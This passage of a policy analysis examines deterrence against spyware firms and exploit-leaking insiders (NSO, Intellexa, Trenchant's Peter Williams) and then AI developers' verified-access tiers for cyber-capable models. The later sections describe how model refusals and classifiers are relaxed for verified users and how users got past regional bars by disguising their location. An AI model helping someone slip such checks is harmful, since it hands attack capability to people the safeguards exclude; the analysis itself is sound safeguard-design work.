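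NSO therefore owes about $4.4 million, or roughly $3,200 for each of the 1,400 targets. Under the jury's verdict it would have owed about $120,000 per target. A government that wants to read a dissident's messages could probably afford an extra $3,200, so a spyware company might add it to the price. NSO also had to pay for six years of litigation, and its lawyers faced penalties for disobeying orders to hand over evidence. But a company has little financial reason to stop if it expects to pay a few thousand dollars per target, years later, and only if someone catches it and wins in court.

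### The injunction and the problem of proof

The same October ruling permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. NSO had told the court that an injunction could put it out of business, so it evidently feared this more than the damages. However, the order does not bind NSO's customers or cover Meta's other products.

NSO appealed the liability findings, the damages and the injunction. In December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal because she did not think NSO had made a strong case that it would win on liability, according to MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025). The appeal is before the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), which describes a brief the institute filed in May 2026, lists the case as still in the briefing stage.

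In June 2026, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, accused NSO of breaking the injunction. Meta alleged that NSO had sent users links to malicious websites and tested its products on WhatsApp accounts and groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta files suit against Israel's NSO Group for targeting WhatsApp*. WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of court. Its evidence came from one Meta security engineer, who had found 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO test accounts and were connected to NSO's infrastructure.

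In October, Judge Hamilton denied WhatsApp's request to hold NSO in contempt. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that the judge wanted "clear and convincing evidence" and thought WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding details. WhatsApp withheld them because a full account of its detection methods could help NSO avoid detection next time. Apple dropped its lawsuit against NSO in September 2024 for a similar reason.

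The court ruled that WhatsApp had failed to prove a violation, which leaves open whether NSO committed one. The ruling also shows that two of the six conditions for reaching an offender can conflict, because a platform may have to reveal how it detects misuse in order to get a penalty. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now argues that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". That is probably too pessimistic, because courts can often keep sensitive evidence from the public. But the defendant's lawyers usually have to see enough of it to answer the accusation, and a company may not trust the other side with its methods.

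WhatsApp can also close a suspicious account without proving anything to a judge. This protects users sooner than a contempt ruling would, but NSO or anyone else can then open another one.

### The defence that only governments buy

NSO argues that its technology helps governments fight terrorism and serious crime. The argument has some merit. Police sometimes have a warrant for a phone they cannot get into, and a supplier cannot supervise every investigation in every country it sells to. If a government lies about its targets, the supplier's only mistake may be believing it.

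In the WhatsApp case, Hamilton found that NSO itself had taken WhatsApp's program apart to work out how to deliver spyware through it, so the ruling did not depend on what NSO believed about its customers. A company can hardly pass responsibility for that work to a customer. The Greek court went further by convicting the four defendants over the spying itself.

Being a government is also weak evidence that a customer is safe. ICIJ reports that Intellexa's customers have included Egypt's intelligence services; Vietnam's government, which tried to hack the devices of American officials; and the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group now at war with the country's army. A policy of selling only to governments would have allowed most of these sales.

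Even a carefully chosen customer cannot guarantee that an exploit stays secret. In a brief supporting WhatsApp in the Ninth Circuit, Access Now (2026) and ten other organisations cite a 2024 report that Google had caught Russian hackers reusing exploits from NSO and Intellexa. The hackers might have bought the exploits, stolen them or copied them from an attack they observed. Vetting the original buyer would not have prevented any of these.

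A spyware company may have an office and named directors and still be beyond the reach of the law if its home government doesn't want a foreign court to learn about its sales. The brief also cites a January 2026 *El País* report that Israel had blocked a Spanish judicial investigation into Pegasus.

### How blacklists, sanctions and visa bans work

The United States has also acted against spyware companies without taking them to court. In November 2021, the Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. In March and September 2024, the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Dilian, Hamou, Bitzios and others linked to Intellexa. The State Department has restricted visas for people involved in the spread of commercial spyware.

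Governments can impose sanctions without first winning a conviction in court. Sanctions work by threatening businesses that are easier to punish, such as an American hardware supplier or a bank that handles dollars, which then stop dealing with anyone on the sanctions list.

| Measure | Who has to obey | What the listed person or company loses | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone who exports American goods, software or know-how | Supplies that need a licence, which officials usually refuse | Selling spyware and taking American investment |
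| Financial sanctions | Americans and anyone who uses the US financial system | Assets in the US, American business partners and often foreign banking | Trading through banks and partners that do not need the US |
| Visa restrictions | American consular and border officials | Travel to the US | Working and travelling elsewhere |

Foreign banks often refuse to serve people on the Treasury's list, even where local law would allow it, because they could lose access to dollar payments. Their refusal, a bit like PayPal closing the accounts of booters, makes business slower and more expensive for the people on the list, but some of them will find another way to get paid.

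Visa restrictions are weaker, but they can affect employees as well as owners. A young programmer who hopes to work in California might turn down a job at a spyware company to keep that option. The restrictions have little effect on people who don't plan to visit the United States.

Sanctions apply to specific people and companies, so a new company with a new owner may escape them for a while. Treasury sanctions automatically cover any company at least 50% owned by people on its list, but those people can transfer shares to a friend or former colleague. ICIJ found that several executives with links to Intellexa had set up businesses in Portugal. One was Hamou's skincare company, which may be unrelated to spyware.

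Officials can lift sanctions as easily as they impose them. In December 2025 the Trump administration removed Hamou and two other Intellexa executives from the sanctions list but left Dilian on it. The Greek court convicted Hamou two months later. Removing people who really have left the industry encourages others to leave. But if executives think they can get off the list by waiting for a friendlier administration, they have less reason to change what they do.

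### What happened to NSO and Intellexa

NSO acts as though the blacklist hurts it. According to press reports that Access Now cites, NSO tried and failed to get off the list in 2025 and was still lobbying in Washington in 2026. The company probably also lost the American government as a valuable potential customer, because a 2023 executive order prohibits American agencies from using commercial spyware that poses risks to national security.

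But NSO remained solvent and stayed in business, and in October 2025 it confirmed that American investors had acquired it. The Entity List restricts what Americans can export to NSO but doesn't stop them from buying the company. A change of owner can be a sign that a company is in financial trouble or that investors expect the restrictions to end. American ownership also puts the people who control NSO more firmly within the reach of American courts, which could make the injunction easier to enforce. The new owners may also be better at lobbying the American government.

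Scott-Railton called the injunction a huge competitive disadvantage for NSO, because a product that can't go through WhatsApp is worth less to customers. NSO's spokesman replied that customers would continue to use its technology. Neither statement includes the number of customers or employees who left.

Intellexa seems to have coped with sanctions fairly well. In May 2024, after the first round of sanctions, someone used its Predator spyware to hack the phone of Teixeira Cândido, an Angolan journalist. Amnesty found that another Predator operator targeted a human rights lawyer in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The Record reports that researchers still detect Predator infrastructure around the world.

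An attack more than a year after the first sanctions suggests that somebody was still maintaining Predator. Phone makers keep fixing the flaws that spyware relies on, so without new exploits Predator would probably work on fewer and fewer phones. These attacks do not prove that Intellexa made new sales after the sanctions, because its customers operate Predator themselves and the Angolan operator may have bought it earlier.

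The Greek convictions may do more damage than the sanctions. Scott-Railton told The Record that many countries could extradite the four to Greece, and that no bank would want them as customers if they fled. His prediction is plausible and fits the research on how much people with something to lose fear arrest, but no one can check it while the sentences are suspended.

### Has the spyware market shrunk?

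Harming one company does not necessarily reduce the amount of spying. FinFisher became insolvent in 2022, but its former customers could choose among dozens of other suppliers. The injunction binds NSO but none of its competitors. If NSO is at a competitive disadvantage, some of its customers may have moved to its competitors. Villegas Bravo notes that the US Department of Homeland Security has used Graphite, a rival product from Paragon. A government that penalises some spyware companies and pays others may change who supplies the market without making it smaller.

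Bromley and Maletta's figure of 43 companies covers a single point in time, so a similar count from before 2021 would be needed to tell whether the industry has grown or shrunk. Even then, the number of companies could have risen because a large one split into several small ones with new names.

Counts of known attacks depend heavily on who looks for them. Amnesty found Predator on Cândido's phone only because he had become suspicious after a burglary at his office and asked for help. If more journalists have their phones checked, the number of documented attacks will rise even if the real number is falling. The documented number could also fall because the spyware has become harder to detect.

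A better test would compare attacks through WhatsApp with attacks through other messaging services before and after October 2025. If the injunction worked, attacks through WhatsApp should have fallen. If attacks through other services rose while those through WhatsApp fell, that would suggest NSO and its customers had merely switched services. Meta and its competitors have much of the data for this comparison, but Meta is unlikely to publish much of its data because it was reluctant to reveal its methods in court.

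The pending appeal could affect the rest of the industry more than the $4.4 million does. If the Ninth Circuit upholds the finding of liability, any company that sends spyware through an American firm's servers will know that the firm can sue it in the United States, even if the spyware company's customers are immune. Spyware companies could avoid American servers, but that would be difficult because so many of their customers' targets use American phones and messaging apps.

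## Insiders who sell restricted exploits to buyers abroad

A company can choose its customers carefully and still lose its tools to an employee who sells them to somebody else. Such employees are usually within the law's reach, since the company knows their names, has checked their backgrounds and pays their salaries. The threat of punishment should therefore deter them at least as well as it deters anyone else.

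### What Peter Williams sold

Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, finds zero-days, writes exploits for them, and sells the exploits only to the US government and selected allies. Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's electronic spying agency before joining one of the firms that became Trenchant. When he rose to general manager in October 2024, he had already been selling Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker, Operation Zero, for two and a half years.

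Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which draws on court papers, reports that the Trenchant executive used the name "John Taylor" in April 2022 to negotiate a price of $240,000 in cryptocurrency for his first sale. A contract from December 2023 promised $2 million, and the last, in June 2025, promised $500,000. He could earn more by keeping an exploit working after the software's maker fixed the flaw. In one case he agreed to at least three months of this support at $10,000 a month, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

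The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025) charges Williams over eight stolen trade secrets, seven in one count and one in another. Officials call them "cyber-exploit components". Trenchant sold some components separately and others as parts of larger tools, so the eight may not all have been complete exploits. Prosecutors have not said publicly which software the components attacked.

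Williams received about $1.3 million from the contracts, which were worth up to $4 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period.

In his plea agreement, Williams accepted that he had cost his employer $35 million. The figure may well have come from Williams himself, who told FBI agents before they accused him that just two of the stolen items were worth about that much. Prosecutors asked the court to make him repay all of it, but in May 2026 the court set the amount at $10 million, on top of $1.3 million he already owed, as Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reports. The companies' evidence about their losses is sealed, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the actual loss, and neither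 figure measures the harm to anyone whose phone or computer was hacked.

### How the FBI found him

In October 2024 the FBI warned Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant opened an internal inquiry and assigned Williams to oversee it. He also had privileged access to the secure network, including its activity logs.

The inquiry found no sign that outsiders had broken in. In February 2025, Williams told a Trenchant developer on a video call that the company was suspending him, and it later fired him. The developer learned from colleagues that the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He denied it, saying he had worked only on iPhones and had no access to them. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame, but the court papers do not establish whether Williams had encouraged the suspicion.

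The FBI had meanwhile started its own investigation. On 2 July 2025 Williams agreed to an interview, in which he explained how an insider could have taken the code. At a second interview, on 6 August, agents confronted him with his contracts, receipts for the cryptocurrency payments and evidence of his anonymous email accounts. He confessed and said he had used the method he described in July.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025. Each of the two counts carried up to ten years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty to Selling Stolen*. Prosecutors asked for nine years in total, and in February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months. He remained free until the court decided what he had to repay.

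All six conditions for reaching an offender were met in this case, but the first took a long time to meet. The FBI gave its warning 30 months after the first sale, and agents needed ten more months to confront Williams. The first clue seems to have come from the exploit market rather than from Trenchant's monitoring. If the buyers had kept the code to themselves, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

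### Why the threat of prison did not stop him

Williams must have known that selling his employer's exploits to a Russian broker could put him in prison for years. At his 2024 pay of about $775,000, 87 months in prison would cost him $5.6 million in salary. He also has to repay $11.3 million, which brings the total to about $17 million. In Becker's model, a risk-neutral person would risk that loss for a $4 million gain only if they thought the chance of punishment was below about 24%. For the $1.3 million he actually received, the threshold is about 8%.

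These thresholds are probably too high, because the calculation leaves out his freedom, his family life and the rest of his career. On the other hand, he couldn't have predicted the exact penalty, and he may never be able to repay most of the money.

He also seems to have thought he was unlikely to be caught. He finalised the purchase of a $1.5 million house days before his July interview with the FBI, using money linked to the sales for the deposit. He sent the buyer the eighth component days before the interview and was still collecting payments for it afterwards. He had got away with the sales for three years, and his employer had punished somebody else, which probably made the risk seem lower to him.

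Williams gave the court a different explanation, citing depression, burnout and financial pressure, though he accepted that his depression and burnout had not caused the crimes. Prosecutors said any money troubles came from his taste for luxury. He may not have thought much about the risk, in which case the threat of a longer sentence would have done little to deter him.

Williams may also have made the last sale because he thought an eighth theft would add little to his punishment, since stopping in June 2025 would not have undone the first seven. Heavy penalties are much better at deterring people from starting to leak than at getting them to stop. A company or prosecutor could give leakers more reason to stop by promising more lenient treatment to those who confess before anyone accuses them.

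One failure doesn't show that deterrence fails in general. Trenchant's other employees could presumably have earned similar sums, but there is no public evidence that any of them sold exploits to Russia. Other insiders have faced accusations, including an NSO employee accused in 2018 of stealing source code and trying to sell it (Insurance Journal, 2025). But nobody knows how many insiders have sold exploits without being caught, so we can't calculate Williams's actual risk of being caught.

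The case shows the limits of vetting. Williams's years in intelligence made him look like an unusually safe employee, and he may have been one when he was hired, but his circumstances later changed in ways a background check can't predict. Trenchant could have reduced the damage by not putting anyone with such broad access in charge of investigating its misuse.

### The buyer

Operation Zero is the trading name of Matrix LLC, a St Petersburg company owned by Sergey Zelenyuk. The company has brokered exploits since 2021, according to Treasury statements in Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026). It publicly advertises that it resells exploits to customers including the Russian government.

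Operation Zero also advertises what it pays for exploits. In September 2023 it raised its offers for some mobile phone exploits to between $200,000 and $20 million. An insider therefore doesn't need criminal contacts to find a buyer or learn what a stolen exploit is worth. Prosecutors say Williams chose Operation Zero because it paid the most.

Restrictions may push these prices up. A government that Trenchant refuses to supply has to buy elsewhere, and it may be willing to pay more if it can find fewer sellers. If so, a restriction that works well against outside buyers also makes insiders more tempted to sell to them.

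On 24 February 2026, the day Williams was sentenced, the US Treasury sanctioned Zelenyuk, Matrix and five associated people and businesses. MeriTalk reports that the Treasury accused them of trading in cyber tools that threaten American national security. Two of the businesses operate in the United Arab Emirates: Special Technology Services, which the Treasury says Zelenyuk controls, and Advance Security Solutions, another exploit broker. One of the people, Oleg Kucherov, is a suspected member of Trickbot, a gang that carried out ransomware attacks on American hospitals. That connection is worrying, but it doesn't show that Trickbot received Trenchant's exploits.

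The sanctions on Operation Zero were the first under a law that allows sanctions for serious thefts of American trade secrets. They make it illegal for Americans to sell exploits to Operation Zero, even if the sellers wrote the exploits themselves and no export rule covers them. The charges against Williams would not have applied to such a sale, because they depended on his having stolen the code from his employer.

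Williams got a long prison sentence and lost his house and career, and he will probably be deported to Australia afterwards. Zelenyuk lost access to any American assets and to businesses that obey American sanctions. He can avoid arrest by staying in Russia. A broker that serves the Russian government and pays in cryptocurrency may also manage without American banks. The businesses in the Emirates are probably more vulnerable, because local banks have more reason to protect their access to dollars.

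Prosecuting Williams may discourage other employees from selling, but it leaves the buyer free to make them an offer.

### What is known about later use

The Treasury said Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026). It did not name the user.

Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* describes how Williams had earlier discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to Operation Zero. Operation Zero had most likely resold it, directly or through someone else. After that discovery, Williams sold at least one more component.

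The evidence that anyone used the tools in attacks is weaker. When Williams pleaded guilty, US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said the exploits "were likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims". At his sentencing, she said they would have allowed Russia to access millions of devices, which describes only what the tools could do. She did not identify a victim in either statement. Statements from Trenchant and the intelligence agencies about the harm are sealed, so the government may have better evidence than it has published.

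Williams's lawyer argued that his client had chosen the products "least likely to create harm", and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the Russian government would get them. Williams may have chosen the products that way, but he had no control over the tools once he had sold them. It is also hard to believe that an exploit professional didn't know where they might go when the broker advertised the Russian government as a customer.

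### Skills can leak too

In September 2021 the US Justice Department announced a settlement with Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, who had all worked in American intelligence or the military. From 2016 they were managers at a company in the United Arab Emirates that carried out hacking operations for the country's government. They had previously worked for an American company that had a licence for such work and had repeatedly told its staff that Americans would need separate permission to do it for the Emirati company.

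The three men and their colleagues built a system that could break into smartphones without the owner doing anything. When an update from the phone maker made the system less effective, they built another. A stolen exploit becomes less useful as people install the fix, but a skilled employee can write a replacement.

Prosecutors accused the men of computer fraud and of providing military services without a licence. The export controls on intrusion software don't cover services, but the separate American rules on arms exports do. The men agreed to pay $1,685,000 between them and to accept a lifetime ban on US security clearances and limits on their future work. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men complied.

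None of them went to prison, and they paid an average of about $560,000 each. A former spy with a lucrative offer from abroad might consider that an acceptable risk, although the lifetime ban would matter to anyone who hoped to return to government work. Williams's much heavier sentence may make the risk seem less acceptable. But he had stolen from his employer and sold to a Russian broker, so someone who offers only their skills to a friendlier country may not expect similar treatment.

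Skills spread more slowly than code because an expert can work for only so many employers and needs time to train others. No government can take back what an expert knows, but the country they left can still put legal pressure on them if they have family, property or citizenship there.

### How one leak can undo many refusals

The more people who can copy a tool, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose 200 people have access to an exploit and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak within five years is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 20 people it is about 10%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a supplier should worry about how many people have access as well as how trustworthy each one is.

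After a leak, a supplier's earlier refusals may do little to keep a tool from dangerous buyers. The supplier could turn away 99 of them, and a hundredth could still get a copy and sell it to the rest. Making another copy costs almost nothing, and the original owner still has its own, so it may not notice the leak.

The iPhone hacking kit Coruna shows how far a tool can spread. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes its 23 exploits, which worked on iPhone software released between 2019 and the end of 2023. In February 2025, Google caught a customer of a surveillance company using parts of the kit. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the same exploits on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had the whole kit and used it on fake financial websites to steal visitors' cryptocurrency.

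Researchers think Coruna may have originated as an American-built tool, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). Google's account doesn't mention Trenchant or Williams, and Google says it is unclear how the kit spread. The evidence so far is not enough to treat Coruna as a consequence of Williams's thefts. Coruna was also not an isolated case. Google Threat Intelligence Group has since reported finding several surveillance companies and suspected state hackers using another set of iPhone exploits.

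Leaked exploits can spread gradually. The owner of a working zero-day has good reason to limit its use, because each attack gives defenders another chance to discover the flaw. Coruna's first known user chose its targets carefully, and the mass attacks came months later. By then the kit no longer worked on up-to-date iPhones. In January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit in use, Apple had fixed one of the main flaws it relied on. The original restriction may therefore have protected people who installed updates but done little for those who didn't.

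A supplier that learns of a leak can get the flaw patched sooner by reporting it to the software's maker. The supplier's own customers then lose the exploit too, which gives the supplier a reason to delay. Catching the insider also helps, because the buyer loses the person who was keeping the exploit working. But the techniques in a leaked exploit can remain useful after the exploit itself stops working. Google warns that several groups can now combine Coruna's methods with newly discovered flaws.

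### When the tool stays on the supplier's computers

A supplier can avoid handing out copies by running the tool itself and letting customers use it over the internet. Developers offer many AI models this way. Access can still leak if a customer shares an account or a thief steals the password, but the consequences are different:

| | Leaked copy of an exploit | Leaked access to a hosted service |
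|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tool | Anyone with a copy | The supplier |
| What the supplier can see | Usually nothing until someone detects an attack | All use of the account, if it keeps and checks logs |
| How the leak spreads | Each recipient can make more copies | Recipients share an account with limited capacity |
| How it ends | The software's maker fixes the flaw and people install the fix | The supplier closes the account |
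| What the user keeps | A tool that still works on devices without the fix | Anything they saved while they had access |

Suppose a service has 1,000 approved accounts, ten of them leak each year, and the supplier closes each leaked account after an average of ten days. Each year, outsiders then get about 100 days' worth of one account's allowance, while approved customers get 365,000. But if just one of 1,000 customers leaks an exploit, outsiders may be able to use it for years.

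This advantage depends on the supplier noticing the leak. If the supplier takes a year rather than ten days to close each account, unauthorised use rises more than thirtyfold. Misuse by an approved customer can be especially hard to spot because it may look like the customer's normal work.

Closing an account also doesn't erase what the user has already obtained. Someone who uses a capable AI model for one night might leave with a working exploit, which they can copy and sell like any other. Even a brief leak of access to a hosted service can therefore put exploit code permanently beyond the supplier's control, although the supplier might be able to identify the flaw from its logs and warn the software's maker.

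The supplier's own employees are a greater danger. An insider at an AI company who copied the model could give a buyer everything that hosting was meant to protect. The buyer would need suitable computers to run it, but the supplier could no longer see or stop its use. Fixing one flaw would not make the stolen model obsolete, because the buyer could use it to look for others.

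## Identity checks for access to AI cyber capabilities

Anthropic and OpenAI run their strongest models on computers they control, so they can give some customers more help than others. They limit help with hacking by training the models to refuse some requests and by using separate programs, called classifiers, to block suspicious ones. Both companies relax these limits for customers who prove who they are and what work they do.

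OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, while the same model with verified access writes the exploit and tests it. If the user then asks to try it on a live website, the model refuses even with verified access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, builds the attack and runs it on a test server. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests rather than to be more capable.

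### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic used to offer a single level of verified access. In October 2026 it introduced three, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and flight software |
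| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, with delays because of high demand | None |

Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

The person applying needs a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic's *Identity verification* explains that an outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, while Anthropic decides how long to keep them.

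Red Team applicants must also show that they do this work. An established testing firm can point to an accreditation or public credit for a flaw it recently found. A firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a test report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public register, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

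Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, which in June 2026 had ordered it to keep two models from all foreign nationals. Applicants have to show that they have permission to test critical systems and describe what they can't do with Red Team Access. American officials will therefore know who holds the most dangerous permissions, which could help an investigation. But a foreign electricity company may hesitate to tell the US government which of the company's own systems it wants to attack.

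Anthropic keeps users' data by default to watch for misuse, and its staff can review activity that automated monitoring flags. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without the company keeping their data.

### OpenAI's tiers and the physical key

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, relaxes the limits on some general-purpose models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity. Individuals can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI has made a few exceptions.

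OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a large gap between the tiers in how often the company's models complied with advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95% of them. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% with Blue access and 1.5% without it. Becoming a verified individual therefore made almost no difference for these requests, though Blue helps more with everyday work that the classifiers would otherwise interrupt.

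OpenAI has been more cautious with its newer models. Astra was the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capability, and the company initially planned to limit the most advanced features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI now relaxes limits on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra for Red organisations but not for Blue users. GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval in addition to Red.

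Individual applicants go through a government ID check, bank-style customer checks, and an assessment of signals such as device health. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that Persona also handles these checks.

OpenAI also announced that individuals would need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September 2026, but later gave existing users until 1 October. A passkey replaces a password with a secret code that a device uses to prove whose account it is. For Daybreak, the code has to stay on a physical security key that the user plugs into a computer or taps on a phone, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Nobody can copy the code to another device, and a fake login page can't trick the user into typing it. Users who remove their last qualifying key can lose their approval, and would then have to verify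 their identity again.

### What each requirement contributes

| Requirement | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Government ID | Tracing, if somebody can connect an attack to the account |
| Business registration | Jurisdiction, because a court can find the company, its directors and its assets |
| Physical security key | Evidence, because a user can't easily claim that a thief used the account |
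| Data retention and monitoring | Detection, tracing and evidence |
| Signed promise to do only authorised work | Evidence that the user knew the limits, and grounds for a lawsuit |
| Limit on users, all from a named team | A short list of suspects |
| Background checks and proof of past work | Exclusion of some risky applicants, and users with more to lose |
| Rules on regions and owners | A rough guide to jurisdiction |
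| Right to close accounts | Withdrawal of access without a court |

The signed promise may be useful in court. WhatsApp won its case against NSO partly because NSO had violated WhatsApp's terms of service, and an AI developer could make a similar claim against a customer who broke into someone else's network.

An identity check helps investigators name an attacker only if they can trace the attack to the attacker's AI account. Suppose a verified user writes an exploit with an AI model, saves it, and attacks a hospital a month later from another computer. Investigators may find the exploit but no trace of the account. To identify the user, they would have to suspect that an AI model wrote the exploit and ask the right AI developer for records. The developer would also need to have kept the conversation and be able to find it.

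The earlier worked example assumed that an identity check makes tracing certain, which now looks too strong. Suppose investigators have a 40% chance of tracing an attack by other means, and the developer's records independently give them a 30% chance. They would then trace 58% of detected attacks. In the cooperating country, the user's chance of punishment would rise from 14.4% to about 21%, rather than to 36%. The developer's records may add much less for an organisation exempt from data retention.

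Both companies also check people most closely in the tier where the models help least. OpenAI asks a freelancer for a government ID and a physical key. But it may verify an organisation as a whole, and in May it let organisations simply attest that their sign-in systems resist phishing. Anthropic asks the person who submits the application for ID. For the rest of a Red Team, it relies on a statement from the employer that it runs background checks.

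Relying on employers makes some sense because a testing firm has personnel records, can discipline its staff, and would lose clients if an employee attacked a stranger. But Trenchant had the same reasons to be careful, and its general manager still sold its exploits to a Russian broker. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring a separate login and a physical key for every Red user, so that its records identify the person as well as the company.

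### Regions and owners

Anthropic bars any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from a region where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. Majority ownership (more than 50%) is only one example of such control, so a company with a 40% Chinese shareholder could also be ineligible if that shareholder controls the board.

Anthropic worries that Chinese law could force companies to share data, and that these companies could build products for military or intelligence services or use its models' answers to train competing models. The rule applies to all of Anthropic's services, not just the verified tiers.

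OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, and it offers Daybreak in only some of the regions where people can use ChatGPT. In July 2026 it was also tightening its restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions", according to SecurityBrief US.

These regional rules are the closest thing in either programme's published criteria to a check on whether a user could be prosecuted. Anthropic's requirements don't cover whether a user could be prosecuted or extradited. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity, along with "risk considerations". Those considerations could include the applicant's country, but OpenAI's support staff won't tell rejected applicants which checks they failed.

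A rule that bars certain regions can approximate a test of legal reach if those regions happen to include the main safe havens. Excluding Russia does more to keep out users the law can't reach than checking every Russian applicant's passport would. The rule works poorly for people who move. Someone could pass the check in Germany, spend a week writing exploits and then settle in a country that won't extradite them. They would still have working exploits even if the developer closed their account.

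Asking about extradition directly would be difficult. Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens but will prosecute them at home, so a yes-or-no question would wrongly exclude some people whom the law can reach. A developer would instead have to judge how willing each country's police are to act on a foreign complaint, and most governments would probably dislike being assessed this way.

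### What happens to users who break the rules

The most certain penalty applicants face is losing access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a user's permissions at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This matters a lot to a professional who depends on the model, but much less to someone who wanted a single exploit and already has it.

The ID check makes it harder for a removed user to come back, because they would need another person's documents or, at the higher tiers, another company.

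If a developer reports a banned user to the police, that user could be prosecuted. Developers sometimes contact governments. OpenAI shared information with the authorities after banning accounts linked to two covert propaganda campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). These campaigns are a poor guide to hacking by verified professionals, because the police in Russia and Iran are unlikely to arrest the people responsible, whereas a verified user in London has already given the developer a name that British police could use.

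Verified users would have a clearer reason to avoid serious misuse if the developer promised to report it. The promise would need careful wording, because a legitimate penetration test can look exactly like a crime to anyone who hasn't seen the client's written permission. If testers expected every ambiguous request to be reported to the police, some would use another model.

Closing accounts or reporting users deters others only if they hear about it. If developers published how many verified users they removed for misuse and how many they reported to the police, other users could better judge the risk. The total number of removals would be misleading on its own, because developers also remove people by mistake, as OpenAI did in August 2026.

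### How much access leaks

The regional bars do not keep everyone out. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose users in Russia had disguised their location to promote a think tank linked to an influence campaign (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). The Russian campaign in October had also got past the bar. OpenAI rated it Category 5, the highest rating it had given any operation it had disrupted.

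Those users needed only a ChatGPT account. To get Daybreak as individuals, they would also have needed a suitable ID and a physical key. The two bans therefore show that people can get around a location check, but not how often verified accounts leak.

By September 2026, Daybreak had "thousands of defenders" at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). If there were 5,000 defenders and each had the previous section's illustrative 0.1% annual chance of leaking access, about five would leak it each year.

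Anthropic's user limits reduce the risk at each organisation. If each user has the same 0.1% chance of a leak in a year, a team of 75 has about a 7% chance of at least one, and a team of 25 about 2.5%. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, everyone there loses access until it is back within the limit. But Anthropic has not published a cap on the number of organisations. A hundred full Red Teams would have 7,500 users and, at the same rate, seven or eight leaks a year.

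A physical key prevents most leaks that begin with a stolen password. It also makes sharing an account inconvenient, since a user who lends out the key can't easily log in without it. It can't stop a verified user from making requests for someone else, and only monitoring has much chance of catching that.

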